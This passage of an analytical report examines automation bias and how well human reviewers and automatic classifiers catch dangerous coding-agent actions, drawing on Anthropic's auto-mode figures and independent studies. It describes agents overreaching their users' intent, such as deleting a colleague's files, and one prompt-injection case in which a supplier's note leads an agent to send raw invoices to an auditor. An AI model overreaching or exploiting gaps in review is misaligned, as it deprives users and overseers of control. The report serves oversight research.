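Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, because students in a simulator have little experience and little at stake. In simulated flights, the pilots missed about half of the planted automation failures. After a false engine-fire message, nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong.

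Afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" other signs of fire that had never appeared. A reviewer who says "I checked the order and it looked fine" may likewise be sincere but wrong, so a record of which documents the reviewer opened would be better evidence of whether the review was only nominal.

The experimenters also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this doesn't show that feeling accountable was the cause. Careful pilots may simply feel more responsible. (Trials of accountability as a remedy come later.)

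In an experiment comparing two-person crews with people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews were just as likely to miss events the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Requiring a second person to approve an agent's action may therefore add little protection against errors.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a widely cited review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that complacency affects both experts and beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They argue that automation bias also affects both groups and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. In their account, both problems depend on where people direct their attention.

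A more recent study supports the point about experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Experience seems to have helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

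In the crew experiment, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so the claim that training cannot prevent automation bias may be too strong. Plausibly, a recommendation gives trained people something definite to check, but they have no cue to start checking when the system is silent. If so, training should help more at approval gates than when people rely on the agent to escalate.

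Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the person was too trusting, when several mechanisms could produce the same error. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are harmful and it escalates 95% of those. Only about 0.1% of the actions it doesn't escalate are harmful, so it is sensible for the reviewer to spend less time on them, even though this guarantees some omission errors. Telling the reviewer to be less trusting doesn't address this. The company would have to decide how many of the unescalated actions to have checked, and pay for the time.

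### Trust in AI in nine countries

Most early experiments used small groups of Americans and simple automation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz also worked on Directive 3000.09.) Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

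After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answers. The recommendation supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a little knowledge making people overconfident. However, only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the 16% figure is based on little data.

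When the AI gave the advice, a harder round raised the chance of switching by about 3.5 percentage points, while describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7. The harder rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

A bigger limitation is that Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right, so using good advice to correct a wrong answer counted the same as being misled. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds when guessing would have given 2.5. People that close to guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser described as well trained.

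### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analyzed responses to wrong advice separately, using only the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

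Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, including rounds where the advice was correct, compared with 9.0% for the public. The predicted rates for rounds with wrong advice alone were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser, human or AI, was said to be well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), but this made almost no difference to the public.

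These results suggest that automation bias varies considerably between groups, but they don't show that military training reduces it. The cadets scored 77% during practice, while the public scored 52%. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay shouldn't matter because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to believe an AI may well have changed in that time.

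Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to be less prone than the public to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's good advice, but the rates were almost identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These percentages are hard to interpret. They appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those, so an aversion rate near 45% would mean that people rejected nearly all the correct advice they received. Most likely, the count includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. If so, the null result is weak evidence about aversion.

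A seven-second quiz about aircraft is also very different from combat, where a mistake can kill someone and the officer may have other sources to consult. The experiment tested only commission errors, because participants always saw the advice before they could reconsider. It can't show whether cadets would notice a target that the software hadn't flagged.

### When following the machine is rational

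When an automated system is better at a job than the person supervising it, following its decisions may be right even though some of them are wrong. Suppose an agent decides 95% of refunds correctly and a clerk working alone decides 80% correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 23% of refunds, and the agent will be right in 83% of those disagreements. The clerk would therefore be right more often by always siding with the agent than by always overruling it.

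In *Attention and complacency* (2000), the psychologist Neville Moray and the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not by itself prove complacency. Someone with several instruments to watch should look less often at those that rarely fail, and will then miss some failures even with a perfect strategy. To demonstrate complacency, the experimenter has to show that the person looked less often than they should have.

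This is a fair criticism of experiments that count only misses. It is less convincing against the Skitka experiment, because the students knew the instruments were always right and could have read them. The pilots with the false fire warning also had other instruments to consult, although shutting down an engine that might be on fire is easier to defend than approving a refund without looking at it.

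If the clerk always sides with the agent, human review catches none of the agent's errors. To be useful, the clerk must recognise the 17% of disagreements in which the agent is wrong, which usually requires evidence the agent didn't have or didn't use. A company that can't give its reviewers such evidence can expect them to approve nearly everything, and it would be unfair to blame this on laziness.

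### An approval queue for a good agent

People can catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, when the automation is reliable, when they have a heavy workload, or when they are short of time. An approval queue for a good agent tends to combine all four conditions. As the shop's agent improves, the clerk sees fewer mistakes and has a longer record of the agent's good decisions to rely on. The manager sees that almost every request is fine and gives the clerk other work or connects a second agent to the same queue, so the clerk has more to do and less time for each request.

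None of these experiments varied all four factors at once, so they can't show how much worse the combination is than any single factor. The effects may overlap, since time pressure can't make a reviewer read less if they already read nothing. Tests with AI coding agents, covered next, are closer to the real task.

A lower catch rate also doesn't mean more harm gets through. The Wolfe results roughly illustrate this, if we assume clerks reviewing refunds miss errors as often as the volunteers missed the tools they were searching for.

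| In 1,000 requests | One in ten is harmful | One in a hundred is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 16% | 30% |
| Harmful requests approved | 16 | 3 |
| Harmful requests caught | 84 | 7 |

With the better agent, the reviewer misses nearly twice the share of errors, but the shop approves far fewer bad refunds. The review gate is also much less useful, because it stops seven errors instead of 84.

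The agent may get worse again, for example after an update to its model, while the reviewer's habits stay the same. If one request in ten became harmful but the clerk still missed 30% of them, the shop would approve 30 bad refunds per thousand requests instead of 16. The vigilance experiments make this plausible. According to the National Academies review, people who first practised with rare signals later performed worse than people who had practised with common ones, even when both groups then faced the same number of signals.

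It is uncertain how far these findings apply to people reviewing an agent's requests. Most of the experiments used simple images, lights or dials, and the results for more complicated displays are inconsistent. In one experiment, watching three displays made performance decline almost immediately. In others, people who monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. A refund request contains reasons and documents to think about, which may keep a clerk more engaged than watching a clock hand would. It also takes longer to check properly, which gives the clerk a stronger reason to skip the check.

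### The skill needed to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a problem that develops over years. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and after years of watching, the operator has had little practice. The machine is also most likely to hand over control when something unusual has happened and the job is harder than normal.

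Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of supervisors hides the problem, because they learned the job by hand before it was automated. A clerk who spent five years settling complaints may notice an odd refund. A new employee who has only approved the agent's proposals has had much less chance to learn what one looks like, and may not know how to settle the complaint if the agent is unavailable.

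Her essay draws on experience and earlier research, not an experiment, but a Polish study of colonoscopies offers some recent evidence for its argument. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall.

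Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise regularly on a simulator. The shop could have its clerk settle a few complaints each day without seeing what the agent proposes. This would take longer than approving the agent's answers, but the clerk would stay in practice, and the shop could compare their decisions to find mistakes by either one.

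## Controlled tests of people approving agents' actions

Anthropic based its argument for making auto mode the default in Claude Code partly on an experiment in which people answered a coding agent's permission prompts.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

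The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that replaces most of the user's approvals, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also compared the two command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
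|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Every command in the table was dangerous, so blocking was always right. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

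A catch rate this low would make most of the online shop's review gates cost more than they save. If the clerk catches 13.6% of wrong refunds instead of 90%, the smallest refund worth reviewing rises from $53 to $350.

### Fatigue explains only part of the result

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but testers missed five in six dangerous commands even at the start. If they had kept to the early rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

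Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic's article doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the command or how many testers saw it late, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

The testers also did far worse than the volunteers in Wolfe's search for rare tools, who knew what to look for and missed at most 30%. The testers had a coding task to finish, and nobody had told them that the purpose was to catch dangerous commands. The study therefore measures what people do when prompts interrupt other work.

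### Own product, borrowed projects

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It both judged which commands were "clearly dangerous" and wrote the classifier's rules, so the test may have favoured the kinds of danger the classifier already looked for. The article doesn't report how many different commands there were. If there were only ten, a classifier that always caught nine and always missed the tenth would score about 90%.

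The article also gives no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment, so we can't tell whether testers failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to reject anything.

Testers had little to lose in someone else's test environment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that how closely they oversaw agents depended on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. Developers protecting their own work might therefore catch more than 13.6%.

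Other features of the study could make 13.6% too high. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and real prompts can be harder to judge than a clearly dangerous command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

Planting only one command per person kept testers from becoming suspicious after catching the first one. But the results can't show whether about one tester in seven was always careful or every tester was careful about a seventh of the time. A company could look for careful reviewers in the first case, but would have to change the working conditions in the second.

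These problems probably don't explain all of the 75-percentage-point gap, but they are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to a particular company's reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

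### The classifier as a substitute reviewer

In March 2026, Anthropic published worse results for an earlier version of the classifier. That version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on such overreach.

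The miss rate partly reflects a choice by Anthropic. The classifier's quick first pass, on its own, missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. The slower second stage clears most of those false alarms and lets more harmful actions through. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are overreaching:

| | Overreaching actions missed | Ordinary actions stopped |
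|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | About 3 | About 846 |
| Both stages | About 8 or 9 | About 40 |

In this example, Anthropic accepts about five more harmful actions for 800 fewer false alarms. That could be reasonable for a programmer whose work is easy to restore, but a bank might prefer the first stage alone. The bank can add its own rules about what to block, but Anthropic chose how the two stages work.

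In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

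Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and recommended it mainly to people who would otherwise skip the prompts. Its August comparison was with an average user clicking through prompts, but the new default applies to careful users too. The August article still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Anthropic hasn't shown how a careful reviewer would do on the commands from the tester study, so the size of the regression, if there is one, is unknown.

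After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate in tests by an outside red team fell from 12% to 7%. These tests used deliberate attacks, so neither figure estimates how often the classifier misses in ordinary work.

### Limits that the user never stated

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checkers of Claude Code and two other coding agents. The tasks included cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a correct answer listing what the agent could change, but the user's request often didn't state all the limits. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's file, and the checker approved the deletion.

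Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the limits (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%). The other two checkers approved 80% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the limits. The samples are small and the classifier is inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, it approved ten in one run and 16 in another.

Yang and colleagues chose tasks with ambiguous limits, so the 54% isn't an estimate for everyday work. But together with Anthropic's figures, it suggests that the classifier does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. The classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, 17% of real overreaching actions and about half of the actions that broke an unstated limit. However, the classifier versions and tasks differed.

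When Yang and colleagues added the limits to each request, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the same actions, down from 67%, and wrongly blocked 2%, down from 42%. In 384 new runs with the limits stated at the start, none of the three agents proposed an action that broke them. Stating a limit in the request, such as "delete only my own files", may therefore prevent more trouble than either kind of reviewer.

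A stronger model was less useful. It seemed to reduce Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to give verdicts, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In another set of tasks, the stronger model wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

Yang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers. But the person who asked for the clean-up knows whose files they meant and could catch the mistake if the approval prompt showed who owned each file, while the classifier can only infer what the person meant. This is a good reason to keep human review for some actions. Anthropic's study couldn't test this advantage because a reviewer doesn't need to know the user's intentions to reject a clearly dangerous command.

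### People who blocked about half

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise a simulated assistant. Over one day, the assistant took 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks.

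One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and approved 94% of the necessary ones.

The participants' job was easier because more than a third of the actions should have been rejected, there were only 18 prompts, each prompt used plain language, and the participants had no other work to do. But the overreaching actions were less obviously wrong. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

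For a second group of 44, a model let eight harmless actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants approved 46% of the seven. They blocked no more than the first group had, even though they had fewer prompts to read and should have refused most of them. In the shop, a second model that flagged every suspicious refund would save the clerk a lot of reading, but the clerk could still approve the bad ones.

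A third group of 35 participants chose their own autonomy settings before the day began, picking "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

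Participants were asked to approve 56 overreaching actions that they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. The "ask" setting is less cautious than it may look, because it only postpones the decision until the agent has a specific and perhaps attractive proposal.

Yan finished filling the third group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar among the people assigned at random. The study involved no real money or messages. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake.

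*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used actions that broke an explicit instruction. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only the last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

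Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. There were four kinds of prompt, with 20 people seeing each:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
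| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

With the fullest prompt, reviewers were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Their sensitivity, as calculated in signal detection theory, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. They also became more willing to reject, which explains why they approved slightly fewer safe requests. The groups were small, and the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, but the broader pattern suggests that poor review partly comes from missing information. At 200 requests a day, the fullest prompt would take a reviewer almost two hours, about twice as long as the short description.

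### Checking the work and still missing the error

Anthropic's testers may have approved commands without reading them. People in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) usually did check the agent's work, but often checked the wrong thing.

Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code contained an error that an automatic check exposed. In the last two, the error was silent, meaning the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

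Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required check, such as by trying an example or asking the agent to look again. These extra checks often had nothing to do with the error. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise what it meant.

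Participants were often confident when they were wrong. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a silent error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was a better sign, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on errors they recognised and 5.8 on those they missed. More skilled programmers did better, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people.

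A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the laboratory finding that people monitor reliable automation less closely.

The participants were reviewing finished code, which takes more work than answering a permission prompt. A log of their activity would have recorded real checking in most cases. A company that requires reviewers to open the file or run a test can therefore prevent some approvals given without checking and still miss most of the errors.

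### Approving a plan step by step

A reviewer can also make an agent's work worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Some could edit the agent's plan beforehand. Some had to review each step as the agent carried it out, and could approve it, give feedback or choose a different action.

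Three of the plans had flaws. For each flawed plan, between 79% and 97% of the people in each group that couldn't edit the plans said they trusted it. Editing improved one flawed plan but made all three good plans worse on average.

When the agent wrote the plan alone, it finished an average of 54% of tasks correctly without review of its steps and 53% with it. Review did help on the trip task, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, raising the share of correct trips from 6% to 23%. On four of the other tasks, review slightly lowered the share of correct results, but none of these drops was large enough to rule out chance.

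Step-by-step review helped where the agent often made a mistake that a person could spot by rereading the request. Elsewhere, it gave people more chances to spoil a correct step. The gate formula includes only the harm from wrongly rejecting a good action, so it would underestimate the harm from a reviewer who replaces a good action with a bad one.

### How the results compare with Anthropic's

The independent studies agree with Anthropic that people let many bad actions through, but their catch rates are much higher.

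| Study | What people reviewed | How much of it was bad | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during coding work | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Yan, approving every action | A day of everyday actions | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Requests from an assistant | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | The same kinds of request | 6 of 12 requests | 76% |
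| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | 2 of 6 tasks had a silent error | 39% |

Part of the difference probably comes from how rare the bad actions were. In Anthropic's study, a tester might approve dozens of harmless commands before meeting the dangerous one, while in the independent studies at least a third of the cases were bad. Real work is closer to Anthropic's study in this respect, so the independent studies' catch rates are probably too high for a company with a good agent. But Anthropic's testers had less at stake than employees would, and they had a coding task to distract them, so their 14% catch rate may be too low for someone whose main job is reviewing.

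The best human rate in the table, 76%, is below the classifier's 89% on Anthropic's commands and 83% on its real examples of overreaching actions. However, the reviewers and the classifier judged different actions, and the classifier caught fewer than half when the user hadn't stated their limits. No study in the table had careful, well-informed reviewers and a classifier judge the same realistic actions, which is the comparison that matters most for high-stakes work.

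The independent studies also don't confirm that people get worse as a session goes on. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The feedback may have helped, or they may have learned to expect hidden errors. Yan's session had only 18 actions, too few to produce much fatigue.

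The idea that people review requests less closely as they accumulate is still listed as a hypothesis to test in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers published in November. Anthropic's figures, which fall from 17% to 5%, are direct evidence for it, but they come from one company and from different people at each stage. A stronger test would plant several bad requests at random points in each person's session and compare the person's early answers with their later ones.

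## Usage records: how settings and approval habits change over time

The experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, but the changes that Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook described took months or years. Researchers need records of real use to find out whether people who run agents loosen their settings and habits in the same way. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code.

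### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's agents. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops.

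Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, so some of these users may only have been turning off prompts they had never wanted. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. If such heavy users were more inclined to use auto-approve from the start, the share would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

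Anthropic found a related pattern among companies that build their own agents on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude estimated these shares from the text around each call, so it could have missed a review that happened elsewhere.

### Supervision by exception or lost vigilance

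Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. A new user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. This is supervision by exception, in which the user moves from being "in the loop" to "on the loop." A less favorable explanation is automation complacency, meaning that users have stopped checking and a few extra interruptions don't make up for the approvals they no longer give.

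Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support Anthropic's view, because many interruptions have little to do with catching a harmful action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, users interrupted in 32% of cases to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, they had enough help to carry on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

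The agent also does more per turn for experts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a novice's message led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If these groups roughly match the new and experienced users in the February study, interruptions fell with experience from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, although they rose per turn. The match is loose because the later study rated people's knowledge of the task rather than counting their sessions.

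Experts also got better results. By the study's strictest measure, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge. Letting an agent run for longer can therefore be a sign of skill. However, a model judged success from the transcript, using evidence such as passed tests and finished work, which is a poor measure of damage elsewhere.

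Independent records show no rise in interruptions over time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the saved code grew from under 20% to over 50%. Users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns throughout. They corrected it or complained after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent wrote everything. These users were still paying attention to the result, but a complaint made after a turn ends can't prevent a harmful action during that turn.

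*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, found that those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve the remaining requests with less scrutiny, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and the difference between them and the other developers could be due to chance.

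In the survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. Experienced users seem to keep checking whether the work is going in the right direction, while paying less attention to whether each action is safe.

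Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after an adjustment for how much and how long people had used agents, which was needed because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

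The most direct evidence of drift also comes from a survey. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of 107 software practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. The true share who became less careful could be higher, because people may not notice the change or may not like to admit it. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so at least some of the skimming is selective.

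### Prompts and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work. The company took this as a sign that people click through prompts by reflex but read plans.

The contrast does show that the same users are willing to refuse the agent something. But users can reject a safe plan because they would prefer another approach, and they lose little by doing so because no work has begun. At a prompt, they decide whether to allow one step of work they have already requested, and the answer should usually be yes. Even very attentive users would therefore probably reject far more plans than prompts.

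Automatic checkers also approve nearly everything, even though they don't get tired. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Its Auto-review feature uses a second agent to review requests to act outside the sandbox. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, also has a feature called Auto-review.

| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
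| Claude Code users | Plans | 61% |
| Cursor's Auto-review | Actions not already covered by a rule or a sandbox | About 96% |
| Claude Code users | Permission prompts | 97% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | 99.1% |

The OpenAI figure is from OpenAI's own staff in March 2026, and the Cursor figure is from Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The tools send different actions for review, so the percentages don't show which reviewer is better. They do show that a 97% approval rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence because the right answer was known.

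The approval rate has also risen. Anthropic's March article put it at 93%, so the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the two figures may cover different users. The rate also excludes users who have switched prompts off. If the most impatient users turn on auto-approve, the approval rate could even fall while people review a smaller share of what agents do.

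### Rules that accumulate

Settings are easier to interpret than approvals, because a rule that lets a command run unreviewed has the same effect whatever its author was thinking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing a shell command to run without a prompt as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which skips almost every check.

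This is the fastest change in any of these records. At that pace, every active user would have such a rule within a year, so the growth has to slow. Part of the growth comes from how it is measured. A rule stays until somebody deletes it, so the share of users with at least one can keep rising even if people write new rules no faster than before.

The software also makes it easier to add a rule than to review old ones. A user approving a shell command can choose "Yes, don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, that choice is permanent for that command in that project, but for file edits it lasts only until the session ends. A developer who chooses it for a shell command in March may still be skipping the prompt in September. By June, 62% of users had either chosen this option for a shell command or used bypassPermissions.

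UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects. Many contained very broad rules:

| Command allowed without a prompt | Share of files | What it lets the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Any "find" command | 29.0% | Search for files, and run any other command on them |
| Any "rm" command | 22.2% | Delete files permanently |
| Any "curl" command | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any web address |
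| Any "git push" | 19.7% | Send code to a shared project |
| Any Python command | 14.5% | Almost anything |
| Any "bash" command | 2.6% | Anything the user could do from the command line |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. According to UpGuard, Claude Code proposes rules to users who keep approving similar commands. A useful rule has to cover commands that differ slightly from the ones already approved, so the proposed rule may be much broader than anything the user has seen. For example, a user who approves five harmless downloads can end up allowing downloads from any address.

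Developers normally keep these files out of public projects, so the ones who published them may be less careful than most. UpGuard also sells security products and has reason to stress the risks. But it counted files rather than developers, and one developer may have a file for each project, so the share of developers with a broad rule in at least one file could be higher than the share of files with such a rule.

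Anthropic's own figures for broad rules are larger, but it is unclear which users they cover. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programming languages such as Python. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who has written a rule has written one that amounts to full permission. If they are shares of only the users with rules, about a quarter of active users have such a broad rule.

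### Why "allow any Python command" removes the gate

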